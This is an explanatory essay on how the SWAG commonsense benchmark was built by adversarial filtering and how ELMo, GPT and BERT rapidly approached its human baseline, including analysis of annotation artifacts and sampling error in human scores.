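# How quickly adversarially filtered benchmarks saturated after ELMo and BERT

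## Language benchmarks and contextual representations in 2018

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. It stays useful as long as better models score higher on it. Some language benchmarks have stayed useful for years and others for only months. One attempt to make them last is adversarial filtering, in which test makers choose questions that a particular set of models answers incorrectly, or wrong answers that those models mistake for right ones. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) named the method in *SWAG*. SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations) is a test of everyday reasoning released in August 2018. People scored 88% on it, and the best system tested in the paper scored 59.2%. Two months later, Google's model BERT scored 86.3%.

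### A multiple-choice question and its scores

One SWAG question begins with a video caption: "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". A model has to choose among four endings. The three wrong ones are that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, that she smiles with someone as the music plays, and that she is in the crowd, watching the dancers. The right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The wrong endings are mostly passable English and stay near the topic, so choosing well requires some idea of what people do after sitting down at a piano.

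Models are scored on accuracy, the share of questions for which they pick the right ending. Each question has four possible endings, so random guessing would score 25% on average, and a model's score is meaningful only relative to that baseline.

Zellers and colleagues divided their 113,000 questions into about 73,000 for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. Developers give a model the training questions and their answers, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it picks the right endings. They use the validation questions to choose settings, and report the score on the test questions, which played no part in training. This guards against memorising, but if the right answers throughout the collection share some accidental pattern of wording, a model can learn the pattern from the training questions and use it to answer the test questions.

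The human baseline is the score people get on the same questions, usually on a small sample. For SWAG, five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered 100 questions, and their majority vote was right on 88. A single worker scored 82.8%, and the paper's first author, serving as the expert, scored 85%. With only 100 questions, sampling error alone gives the 88% a margin of about six points either way, while a model's score on 20,000 questions is accurate to within a point. A gap of two or three points between a model and people on SWAG could easily be due to sampling error.

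Headroom is the distance between the best model's score and either the human baseline or the ceiling. When SWAG was published, its headroom was 28.8 points to the human baseline and 40.8 points to a perfect score, though the practical ceiling of most benchmarks is slightly below 100% because some questions have doubtful answer keys. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models because their scores bunch near its ceiling. Older work often uses "saturation" more loosely, for the moment when models reach the human baseline, which can happen well before a benchmark stops separating them. SWAG's human baseline is 88%, for example, and the test would still separate a model that scored 88% from one that scored 95%. A benchmark's lifetime, the time from its publication to a stated end point, therefore depends a good deal on the end point chosen.

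### Annotation artifacts

The clearest evidence that incidental wording matters came from natural language inference. In this task, a model receives a premise sentence and a hypothesis sentence and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The best-known dataset, the 2015 Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), had roughly 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers were shown a premise taken from an image caption and asked to write three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

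In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. It should be close to impossible to tell whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise that is missing. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI, but fastText reached 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with a wider range of genres, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

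This happens because people who have to write many sentences quickly fall into habits. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker replaced the details with the vaguer "at least three people" to write the entailed hypothesis. The worker then invented a purpose for the neutral one, that she sells sticks to provide for her family, and added a "not" for the contradiction. Each habit leaves what researchers call an annotation artifact, an unintended pattern in the wording of answers that reveals the right one. A classifier can detect these patterns without the premise.

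To find the traces, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log( p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) )

The value is zero if a word appears under a label as often as expected by chance, and positive if it appears more often. Words like "nobody" and "no" were associated with contradiction, "outdoors" and "animal" with entailment, and "because" and superlatives with neutral. Even "cat" was associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the original photographs showed dogs. The instructions may be partly to blame, since their worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Length also differed by label. Neutral hypotheses had a median of nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. No single clue was very frequent, which makes such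 artifacts hard to remove by hand.

These clues would matter less if only crude classifiers used them, so Gururangan and colleagues also tested stronger models that received both sentences. They split the SNLI test set into an Easy part, containing the pairs that fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and a Hard part, containing the rest. One of the stronger models was ESIM, a leading inference model of the time and later the base of the best system in the SWAG paper. It scored 85.8% on the full test set, 92.6% on the Easy part and 71.3% on the Hard part. Their conclusion that such models relied heavily on artifacts seems right, but the size of the drop does not cleanly measure that reliance. Some Easy pairs are also easy for legitimate reasons, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. ESIM's score on the Hard part was also well above chance for three labels, so it had learned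 something about inference too.

Other datasets had the same problem as SNLI. Poliak and colleagues, working in parallel, trained hypothesis-only models on ten inference datasets, and on six of them the models scored higher than always guessing the most common label would, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019). The Story Cloze Test, in which a model picks the better of two endings to a short story, was closer to SWAG's format. Two groups showed in 2017 that models trained on the endings alone could match or beat the best published systems.

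Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing the Easy examples might not work. Deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a clue to those labels. For future datasets they proposed, among other remedies, adversarial systems that flag overused tricks during data collection. Roy Schwartz, one of the paper's authors, also worked on SWAG, which automates a version of that idea by using classifiers of writing style to help choose the wrong endings. On the finished SWAG, fastText scored 29.0%, barely above chance.

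### From fixed word vectors to BERT

A neural network computes with numbers, so a language system first has to turn each word into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. In the mid-2010s, the standard method was to use fixed word vectors such as GloVe, from 2014. GloVe derives its vectors from counts of which words occur near which others in a very large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Each word has the same vector in every sentence. Devlin, in *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, illustrates the drawback with "bank", which has the same GloVe vector in "open a bank account" and "on the river bank". A model built on such vectors has to use its scarce labelled training questions to learn how neighbouring words change a word's meaning.

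ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) moved much of the work of interpreting words in context into pretraining, which needs no labels. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained a pair of language models on about 30 million sentences. Both were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. The forward model predicts each word from the words before it, and the backward model predicts each word from the words after it. Joining the two models' internal states end to end gives a contextual representation, a vector for the word that depends on the sentence around it. In GloVe, which gives each word a single vector, the nearest neighbours of "play" are words like "playing", "game" and "football". With ELMo's language model, the nearest neighbour of "play" in a sentence about a Broadway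 production is "play" in another sentence about actors, while the nearest neighbour of "play" in a baseball report is "play" in another piece about sport.

The vector that a task model receives for a word is a weighted sum over the layers of the network:

ELMo = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

Here h₀ is a context-free vector built from the word's spelling, and h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two LSTM layers, each with its forward and backward halves joined. The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ add up to one, and γ scales the result. The task model learns the weights and γ, which is useful because the layers capture different information. The first LSTM layer did better at identifying parts of speech, while the second did better at distinguishing the senses of a word.

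ELMo's weights normally stay frozen while the task model trains. A researcher runs each sentence through ELMo, attaches the resulting vectors to the ordinary word vectors, and feeds both into the existing task model. This raised ESIM's accuracy on SNLI from 88.0% to 88.7%. On SWAG, ESIM scored 52.7% with GloVe vectors and 59.2% with ELMo's. Peters and colleagues use "fine-tuning" to mean one extra pass of language modelling over the task's text, ignoring the labels, after which the weights are fixed again. The term later usually meant further training of all of a pretrained model's weights on the task itself.

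OpenAI's GPT, introduced in June 2018, is a transformer, a network in which each layer lets every position in a text draw directly on other positions, with learned weights that set how much each one counts. It therefore doesn't have to carry a running summary from one end of a passage to the other. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. According to OpenAI, this took a month on eight graphics processors. They then fine-tuned the whole network on each task, adding only one small output layer.

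Under this procedure, the multiple-choice piano question would become four texts, each made up of the caption, a separator and one of the endings. The network scores each text separately, and a softmax function turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to one. This approach scored 86.5% on the Story Cloze Test, where the previous best was 77.6%. Some of the gain may have come from artifacts, given what researchers already knew about that test's endings.

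GPT works strictly from left to right, so the vector for a word reflects only what precedes it. ELMo covers both sides, but it processes the two directions in separate LSTM layers and only joins their outputs. That October, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced *BERT* (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), a transformer in which every layer uses both sides at once. Next-word prediction cannot train such a network, because information about the word being predicted would reach its own position through its neighbours. Devlin and colleagues therefore hid some of the words. Their training picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to recover them from everything around them. If "piano" is hidden in "She sat down at the piano and set her fingers on the keys", a left-to-right model can use only "She sat down at the", while BERT can also use "fingers" and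 "keys".

During BERT's pretraining, a blank marker replaces 80% of the tokens chosen for prediction, random tokens replace 10%, and the remaining 10% stay unchanged. This mixture keeps the network from depending on the blank marker, which never occurs in real tasks. BERT also learns to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source or came from somewhere else at random.

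BERT was also pretrained on more text than GPT, with 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia compared with GPT's 800 million words from books. The smaller version of BERT had 110 million weights, chosen to match GPT's size, and the larger had 340 million. BERT is fine-tuned in much the same way as GPT. For questions with four answer choices, Devlin and colleagues added one new vector to score the choices and trained it together with all the existing weights.

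### Release dates

ELMo came before SWAG, and BERT came after it.

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 2014 | GloVe word vectors |
| February 2018 | ELMo |
| March 2018 | The hypothesis-only result on SNLI, from Gururangan and colleagues |
| 11 June 2018 | OpenAI's GPT |
| 16 August 2018 | SWAG |
| October 2018 | The BERT paper |
| 2 November 2018 | BERT as open source |

The last date comes from Devlin and Chang's (2018) announcement, *Open Sourcing BERT*. GPT had been public for two months when SWAG appeared, but Zellers and colleagues tested LSTMs, sentence encoders and simpler classifiers, and no fine-tuned transformers. Devlin and colleagues' revised BERT paper (2019) added a SWAG score of 78.0% for GPT, so the 59.2% understates what public models could already do in August 2018.

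## How adversarial filtering built SWAG

Zellers and colleagues built SWAG without fine-tuned transformers. An LSTM language model, the generator, wrote more than a thousand candidate endings for each question. A group of small classifiers, the adversary, chose which to keep, and crowd workers checked what was left. Any clue that the adversary could not detect could remain in the test.

### Captions and candidate endings

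The right endings come from descriptions of real videos. Zellers and colleagues took pairs of consecutive captions from two collections. ActivityNet Captions covers about 20,000 YouTube clips of 203 kinds of activity, and the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge has 128,000 captions from film scripts and audio descriptions. Neighbouring film captions can describe events far apart in time, so the team dropped pairs with a gap of more than 25 seconds. The second caption in each remaining pair describes what really happened next, which guarantees one physically possible answer that nobody had to invent.

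A parser then split the second caption into its opening noun phrase and the verb phrase that follows. The first caption and the noun phrase form the context, and the verb phrase is the right ending. In the piano question, the noun phrase is "She" and the verb phrase is about setting her fingers on the keys.

The wrong endings had to come from somewhere else, and there was good reason not to ask people to write them. As a precaution, the Story Cloze Test had the same worker write both the right and the wrong ending to each story, and all nine of its original baseline systems scored close to chance. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, nevertheless reached 72.4%, against 50% for guessing, with a linear classifier that never saw the story and used only the length of the ending and short sequences of words and characters. The wrong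 endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". People apparently write differently when they are trying to write something wrong, even if nobody asks them to change their style.

The SWAG team generated endings with an LSTM that they pretrained on books and then trained further on the video captions. It produced 1,023 different endings for each context. The team trained five copies, each on a different four-fifths of the captions, so that no copy had to complete a caption whose real ending it had already seen. They also avoided beam search, a common way of generating text that keeps only the likeliest partial sentences at each step, because it would have made the generated endings more predictable than real captions and so easier to spot.

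The wrong endings were usually on topic but often physically odd. For example, after a man pours egg batter into a pan, one wrong ending is that he "stirs the dough into a kite".

### What "adversarial" means in the definition

Zellers and colleagues define an adversarial dataset by how badly a classifier does on it after training on it:

I(D, f) = (1/N) × Σᵢ L(f with weights θᵢ\*, example i)

θᵢ\* = the weights that minimise L(f, D without example i)

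D is a dataset with N examples, and f is a family of classifiers, meaning one design with all the possible settings of its weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's predictions get worse. I is the average loss when each example is set aside in turn and f is trained on all the others, then tested on that example. The dataset is adversarial with respect to f if this average is high, which means f fails on new questions even though they come from the same source as its training questions.

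The definition depends on the model f, so a dataset is adversarial only with respect to a particular model. The same questions could give a high error I for a bag-of-words classifier and a low one for BERT.

The definition also doesn't refer to people. A dataset with a random answer key would have a high I for every classifier, because there would be nothing to learn. SWAG therefore needed human checks to distinguish hard questions from broken ones.

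Adversarial filtering is a practical substitute for maximising I directly, which isn't feasible. Computing I once takes a separate training run for every example. The choice of endings for one context also changes what the classifier learns about all the others, so one can't choose the best nine of 1,023 for each context separately.

### The filtering loop

Each context starts with nine wrong endings from its pool of 1,023. The program then repeats four steps:

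1. Split the contexts at random into a training part (80%) and a held-out part (20%).
2. Train the adversary on the training part to tell the real endings from the current wrong ones.
3. In each held-out context, find the "easy" wrong endings, which are those that the adversary scores below the real one.
4. Replace up to two of the easy endings with others from the same context's pool that the adversary scores higher.

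The loop stops when the adversary's accuracy settles. The paper is slightly inconsistent about step 4. Its text describes the replacements as endings the adversary gets wrong, which would mean they outscore the real ending, but its pseudocode only requires each replacement to outscore the ending it replaces.

The example below follows the pseudocode for the piano context. To keep it small, the context has three wrong endings at a time instead of nine, from a pool of six instead of 1,023. The scores and the six wrong endings are invented. A higher score means the adversary rates the ending as more likely to be real.

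| Ending | Score in round 1 | What happens | Score in round 2 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real: nervously sets her fingers on the keys | 0.60 | stays | 0.55 | stays |
| A: crowd the in sits piano | 0.20 | leaves | 0.15 | stays out |
| B: plays the piano and plays the guitar | 0.25 | leaves | 0.60 | returns |
| C: climbs into the camera | 0.50 | stays | 0.30 | leaves |
| D: pours the music into a cup | 0.45 | enters | 0.50 | leaves |
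| E: walks over to the horse | 0.80 | enters | 0.65 | stays |
| F: folds the stage and sits on it | 0.40 | stays out | 0.70 | enters |

The context starts with A, B and C as its wrong endings. All three score below the real ending's 0.60, so the adversary answers correctly. The program may replace only two of them, and here it removes A and B. D, E and F all score higher than A and B, so any of them could be a replacement. If the program picks D and E, the wrong endings become C, D and E.

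Other contexts have changed, so the next adversary trains on different data. Suppose most endings with repeated words are gone. The new adversary then no longer marks down B for using "plays" twice, and B's score rises to 0.60. Suppose too that the remaining wrong endings mention cameras more often than real captions do. The adversary learns this pattern, and C's score falls to 0.30. E outscores the real ending, 0.65 to 0.55, so the adversary answers the question incorrectly. C and D are still easy, and the program replaces them with B and F. All three wrong endings now score higher than the real one.

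This adversary would rank the real ending last, but the next one might not. If real endings consistently look less "real" than the generated ones, a newly trained classifier can learn to rank highest the endings that the previous one ranked lowest. Accuracy therefore tends to settle near chance rather than at zero. Repeated training also addresses Gururangan and colleagues' warning that deleting examples can create new clues, because later rounds of filtering can remove clues that a single round could leave in place.

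Because each round uses a new random split, every context eventually lands in the held-out part, on average in one round out of five. The two rounds in the example would therefore usually be several rounds apart. Changing the split should also make the finished questions hard for the adversary however someone later divides them into training and test sets.

### The adversary's four models

The adversary combined four small models, whose outputs fed a final network that scored each ending. The team trained all the parts jointly.

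| Model | What it receives | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) | The lengths of the context and ending, and measures of how predictable the generator finds them | Endings that are too long, too short or too predictable |
| Bag of words | The average of the word vectors in the second sentence | Words that generated endings overuse or avoid |
| Convolutional network | The second sentence, in windows of two to five words | Short phrases typical of the generator |
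| Two-way LSTM | The second sentence, with only the 100 most common words left in and a part-of-speech tag in place of each other word | Habits of grammar and sentence structure |

None of the four filtering models used ELMo, and none took the words of the first sentence as input. The perceptron received a few numbers calculated from that sentence, including how unlikely the ending was under the generator given the context. The other three received only the second sentence. An ending that made no sense after the first caption could therefore pass the filter easily if its wording resembled a real caption's.

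Zellers and colleagues designed the filter to remove stylistic clues without removing the differences in meaning that the test was supposed to measure. The filter's fourth model resembles the Story Cloze classifier, which also replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with part-of-speech tags to isolate style. The team acknowledged that a broader definition of an artifact might include events that are unlikely in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose, but chose not to filter on that basis. SWAG therefore kept some wrong endings that a model with enough general knowledge could reject without looking at the context.

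During filtering, the adversary's accuracy on held-out contexts fell from about 60% to near chance. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), the paper on SWAG's successor, indicates that SWAG's filters had to pick the real ending out of a group. With nine wrong endings in the group, chance during filtering was probably about 10%, compared with 25% on the finished test.

To save time, the team used only the perceptron for the first 100 rounds of filtering. The full group's accuracy dropped substantially only after the other three models were added. Even when a wrong ending's length and predictability looked right, a model could still detect it from its words. So even during SWAG's construction, an ending's difficulty depended on which classifier was used.

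### What the crowd workers checked

The loop left nine wrong endings per context, and workers on Mechanical Turk saw five of them mixed with the real one. Each worker picked the best and second-best of the six and labelled each ending likely, unlikely or gibberish. Zellers and colleagues say on the project's website that the wrong endings are there "to fool machines but not humans". The filtering loop selected endings that fooled machines, but it took the workers to check that they didn't fool humans too.

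Workers ranked the real ending first only 53.5% of the time, and preferred a generated ending in the other cases. They labelled a third of the generated endings likely. Without the workers' check, many SWAG questions would have had more than one reasonable answer.

The team kept a question if the real ending was in the worker's top two, which happened 73.7% of the time. They discarded any gibberish and whichever generated ending had also made the top two. Questions that failed could go back to workers with new endings replacing the rejected ones. In 62% of the final examples, four wrong endings survived, one more than the test needed, so the team dropped the one that workers considered most likely. This made the questions fairer to people, but it may have made them a little easier for models too.

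One worker checked each question, except for the first 1,000, where the team used several to measure agreement. Two workers agreed on an ending's rank (best, second-best or neither) 72% of the time, and on whether it was likely, unlikely or gibberish 64% of the time. The team screened workers beforehand and removed those who too often failed to put the real ending in their top two. Even so, most of the answer key depended on one person's judgment, and some doubtful questions must have got through. Using one worker for most questions saved considerable money, and the whole dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question.

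The team also used the workers' choices to make extra training data. Where a worker had ranked a generated ending first and the real one second, the team made another question with the generated ending as the right answer and other generated endings as the wrong ones. These 25,618 questions are all in the training set and make up about a third of it. Adding them did not help the strongest model, which scored 59.2% when trained only on questions with real endings and 58.5% when trained on both kinds.

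People's selections could have reintroduced a pattern that the filter had removed. The team checked this for length and found that always choosing the shortest ending scored about 27%, close to chance.

### Scores on the finished test

The simplest systems scored close to chance, which is 25%. One counted the causal links between each ending's verb and object in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and scored 26%. Natural language inference training didn't transfer well either. A version of ESIM trained on SNLI, with only a light layer trained on top to adapt its outputs to SWAG, scored about 36%.

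Full training on SWAG greatly improved ESIM's accuracy, to 52.7% with GloVe vectors and 59.2% with ELMo's, but both scores were still far below the human baseline of 88%.

Zellers and colleagues also ran models with part of the question missing and found that the endings alone contained clues to the answer. An LSTM with ELMo vectors scored about 43% when given only the four endings, without the first caption or the noun phrase. Chance was 25%, and the same kind of LSTM with GloVe vectors scored about 32%. Adding the context raised the ELMo version to about 51%, so it could get about 18 of its 26 points above chance from the endings alone.

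Some of those 18 points may be legitimate. A model that has learned from pretraining that people don't stir dough into kites, whatever the context, has learned something about the world. Other points probably came from patterns in the generator's style that ELMo could detect but the adversary could not. The score alone doesn't show how many points came from each source. In both cases, the model isn't working out what happens next from what has just happened, which is the ability SWAG was meant to test.

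ESIM's results point in the same direction:

| Model | Second sentence only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM with GloVe | 35.1% | 52.7% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 45.7% | 59.2% |
| Gain from ELMo | 10.6 points | 6.5 points |

ELMo's advantage over GloVe was larger when ESIM saw only the endings than when it also saw the first sentence. Much of ELMo's benefit therefore probably came from helping ESIM judge the endings by themselves, rather than connect them to the first sentence. Both versions still did better with the first sentence, gaining 17.6 points with GloVe and 13.5 with ELMo.

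The team also took 100 validation questions that the best model, ESIM with ELMo, had missed and showed workers the right ending next to the one the model had chosen. The workers preferred the right ending 94% of the time. Just over half of the reasons they gave were that it fitted the situation better. For instance, after the egg batter goes into the pan, the model gave a 93% probability to the man dropping "the tiny pan onto a plate" and only 5% to him moving the pan around to shuffle the eggs.

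Zellers and colleagues concluded that ESIM with ELMo was already good at rejecting weird and implausible endings, and that the main obstacle was physical understanding. But nearly a third of the workers' reasons for rejecting the model's choice were that it was badly formed or implausible in any context. A stronger model could correct these mistakes by getting better at detecting such endings, without understanding the situation any better.

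The SWAG paper acknowledges that "subtle artifacts still likely remain in our dataset" because the adversary looked only at style and concentrated on the second sentence. It adds that models with ELMo were apparently already using these artifacts. Some of the artifacts were obvious. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) found that the generated endings still contained repeated words and other signs that they had been generated. In one of the SWAG paper's examples, a lady "pours lemon mixture into a glass and pours liquids into asian juice".

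Zellers and colleagues suggested that others could rerun the filter with a better generator and adversary as models improved. They took the wide gap between existing models and people as a sign that artifacts alone would not solve SWAG. This was reasonable given the scores they had, but it assumed that later models would not extract much more from the endings than ELMo had.

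## How BERT nearly closed the gap on SWAG in two months

BERT nearly closed the gap between models and people on SWAG within 56 days of the test's release. Zellers and colleagues posted SWAG on 16 August 2018, and Devlin and colleagues posted the BERT paper on 11 October, according to *Common Sense Reasoning on SWAG*, an archived leaderboard. BERT answered 86.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 59.2% for ESIM with ELMo.

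BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, achieved that score. On the validation questions, it scored 86.6% and the smaller BERT-Base scored 81.6%. The SWAG team kept the test answers hidden and did the scoring itself, so the Google team could not have trained BERT on the answers.

BERT needed very little adapting. The network produces a summary vector C for each pairing of the context with an ending. With V as the one vector added for fine-tuning, the probability of each ending is:

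P(ending i) = exp(V · Cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(V · Cⱼ)

The product V · Cᵢ is a single number, higher for endings that BERT rates as more likely. In BERT-Large, V has 1,024 entries, which were the only weights that didn't come from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues made three passes through SWAG's training questions. They estimated that anyone with the pretrained model could reproduce any result in their paper within an hour on one of Google's AI processors.

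The share of the gap that BERT closed is:

(86.3 − 59.2) / (88.0 − 59.2) = 27.1 / 28.8 ≈ 94%

Measured against a perfect score instead of the human baseline, BERT closed 27.1 of 40.8 points, cutting the older system's error rate by about two-thirds.

### What "human level" could mean

The 94% figure depends on the human baseline of 88%, which comes from only 100 questions. The standard error of a score p on n questions is:

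√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.88 × 0.12 / 100 ) ≈ 0.032

The human score has a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 points, so the true score probably lies between 82% and 94%. BERT had already passed people and closed 119% of the gap if the true score is 82%, but had closed only 78% if it is 94%. Zellers and colleagues would have had to test people on about 1,500 questions to show that BERT's 1.7-point shortfall was more than sampling error.

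Whether BERT beat humans on SWAG also depends on which humans it is compared with. BERT-Large scored above the single worker (82.8%) and the expert (85%) but below the vote of five workers, which cancels out many individual mistakes. *GLUE Human Baseline*, a paper that measured human performance on another set of language tests, describes BERT as outperforming "individual expert human annotators" on SWAG. But SWAG had only one expert, and BERT's lead over him was 1.3 points, while his score has a margin of error of seven points. The data don't establish that BERT was better than an expert, or that it was worse than five workers voting.

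In *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*, Metz (2018) reported in the New York Times that BERT answered the questions "just as well as humans did", which was fair given the sampling error. He added that BERT "was not even designed to take the test". This is true of its pretraining but omits that Google fine-tuned BERT on SWAG's 73,000 training questions before testing it. The crowd workers had no such preparation, so equal scores don't necessarily mean equal ability.

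The archived leaderboard lists 89.9% for RoBERTa in July 2019 and 90.8%, its highest entry, for DeBERTa in June 2020. So the 88% from the vote of five was not the ceiling, as Zellers and colleagues had suspected. But both scores fall inside the 82% to 94% range, so even they don't prove that a model had overtaken people on SWAG.

### GPT's score and the age of the difficulty

GPT had been public for 66 days when SWAG appeared in 2018, but its first published SWAG score appears to date from April 2019, when Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) reported in *AQuA* that it scored 80.2% on the validation questions. AQuA, later renamed CODAH, is a set of questions in SWAG's format that people wrote to fool BERT. The first version of the BERT paper compares BERT with the two ESIM systems and with people, but not with GPT. The revised version, also from 2019, added GPT's score of 78.0% on the test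 questions.

With GPT's score included, the rise from 59.2% to 86.3% breaks down as follows:

| System | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2% (test) | |
| GPT | 78.0% (test) | 18.8 points |
| BERT-Base | 81.6% (validation) | 3.6 points |
| BERT-Large | 86.3% (test) | 4.7 points |

The table mixes test and validation scores, but this probably matters little, since BERT-Large's two scores differed by only 0.3 points. GPT, which already existed when SWAG was published, closes 65% of the gap to the human baseline on its own. The 56 days therefore reflect how long it took for someone to try a fine-tuned transformer on SWAG more than how long it took to invent one.

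BERT's main innovation, using context from both sides of a word at every layer, seems to have helped only modestly on SWAG. BERT-Base scored 3.6 points higher than GPT, which is the same size, but it was also pretrained on more text. When Chen and colleagues ran both models themselves, BERT-Base scored 80.7% and GPT scored 80.2%. Their BERT-Large scored 83.7%, three points below Google's figure, even though they took their settings from the BERT paper, so differences of a few points between these models may depend on who fine-tuned them.

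The larger step was from ELMo to GPT, which replaced the LSTM with a transformer and frozen weights with fine-tuned ones. Zellers and colleagues later measured the effect of freezing on HellaSwag, SWAG's successor. When they froze BERT-Base and trained an LSTM on top, it scored 4.3 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, a substantial loss on a test where BERT-Base was only about 15 points above chance. They suggested that frozen weights may help explain why the ELMo systems struggled on SWAG, though nobody ran the same comparison there.

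### How many training questions BERT needed

HellaSwag, a May 2019 paper by the team that built SWAG, investigated why BERT had come close to human performance on SWAG so quickly. The team first fine-tuned BERT-Large on different numbers of SWAG questions. With only 64 questions, it already outscored ESIM with ELMo, which had needed the full training set to reach 59%. BERT needed more than 16,000 questions to approach the human baseline, and after that its score levelled off.

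Sixty-four questions are far too few to teach a network English or much about everyday activities, so nearly everything BERT needed for that first 59% must have come from pretraining. The slow improvement afterwards is harder to interpret. People need no practice on SWAG, so a model with the same common sense shouldn't need 16,000 examples either. Zellers and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly taught BERT the statistical peculiarities of this dataset, and called such models "rapid surface learners". The learning curve is compatible with that but doesn't prove it, because extra examples could also have helped BERT apply knowledge it already had.

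The result for 64 questions is also a best case. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on 2,241 SWAG questions, 35 times as many, and it scored 28.7%, barely above chance. Fine-tuning BERT-Large on small datasets sometimes fails completely, so on other tasks Devlin and colleagues restarted several times and kept the best run. For their learning curve, Zellers and colleagues made ten passes through the data instead of three and reported the highest validation score from the whole run. So 64 questions can be enough for BERT, but an ordinary training run may well fail with many more.

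GPT was steadier and scored 63.6% in Chen and colleagues' experiment with the same 2,241 questions, about 3% of the training set. This is independent support, since a different team with a different model also beat the best ELMo system using a small fraction of its training data.

### Removing the context and the word order

Zellers and colleagues then took information away from the questions. In one version, they removed the context, so BERT received only the four possible second sentences. In another, they kept the context but shuffled the words in each ending, so the right ending to the piano question might become "keys her the sets nervously on fingers". In a third, they removed the context and shuffled the words.

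| What BERT-Large received | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Context and shuffled endings | less than 10 points lower |
| Endings without context | 74.8% |
| Shuffled endings without context | 60.4% |

A separate BERT was trained on each version, so the scores measure how much a model could learn from the remaining information. The ordinary BERT, which had the full input, didn't necessarily use that information.

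Even so, 74.8% without the context is remarkable on a test of predicting what happens next. BERT scored 61.7 points above chance with the context and 49.8 points above chance without it, about four-fifths as much.

ESIM with ELMo scored 45.7% when it received only the second sentence, 29.1 points below BERT under the same condition. When the first caption was included, BERT's lead was 27.5 points. BERT's advantage over the older system therefore depended very little on the first caption.

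The shuffling result is more ambiguous. BERT was never pretrained on shuffled text, yet it adapted to it and lost less than 10 points. Zellers and colleagues inferred that BERT was mostly matching the words of an ending to the words of the context. That description seems right, but matching words isn't always shallow. Someone who knows that a woman has just sat down at a piano could probably choose the ending with "fingers" and "keys" in it, whatever the word order. Shuffling removes grammar and who did what to whom, but it preserves much of the topic and some of the plausibility.

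BERT still scored 60.4% with both the context and the word order removed, slightly more than ESIM with ELMo scored on the intact questions. The only information left was which words occurred together in each ending. Simple word counts can't explain this result, because fastText, which also ignores most of the word order, scored under 30% on SWAG. The original filter had already removed the patterns that a bag-of-words classifier could find, but BERT found others, which Zellers and colleagues took to be mainly stylistic differences between human and machine writing.

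### Filtering again with BERT

Either SWAG's small classifiers or its LSTM generator could have been the weak point. If the classifiers were the main problem, rerunning the filter with BERT in their place should have made the endings hard again.

Zellers and colleagues ran adversarial filtering on the ActivityNet captions, which supplied a little under half of SWAG, with a newly fine-tuned BERT-Large as the adversary in each round. They did this once with endings from SWAG's LSTM and once with endings from GPT, which they had first trained further on the captions.

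BERT's accuracy settled at about 75% with the LSTM's endings but fell below 30% with GPT's. Chance accuracy was 25%.

Filtering can only choose among the endings the generator has written. The 75% floor means that, for most contexts, the LSTM wrote too few endings that BERT would mistake for real ones. However long the filter ran, a newly trained BERT could still tell most of the remaining endings from human captions. A stronger adversary would therefore not have kept SWAG hard for BERT. It might have lowered BERT's score by about 12 points from the 86.7% it reached on the published questions, though the comparison is rough because those questions also include film captions and had passed a human check.

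Much of the fault therefore lay with the LSTM that generated SWAG's wrong endings, because no choice of adversary could make up for its weakness. GPT, which could have scored 78% on the test, was already available when SWAG came out and could have written the wrong endings instead. But a better generator would not have been enough by itself. When Zellers and colleagues applied SWAG's original style classifiers to endings that GPT had written for how-to articles, the filtering barely lowered BERT-Large's accuracy.

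No crowd workers had checked GPT's endings, so some of the errors behind BERT's score of under 30% were probably choices that a person would also have made. Workers had labelled a third of the LSTM's filtered endings as likely, and a better generator presumably writes more endings that are reasonable. Missing human checks don't weaken the 75% floor, because they can only have made the questions harder for BERT.

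### Machine-written text or better understanding

BERT may have rejected so many wrong endings because they showed signs of being machine-generated, or because the events they describe are implausible. As with ELMo, SWAG scores alone can't separate the two explanations, since the LSTM generated every wrong ending and most are also implausible.

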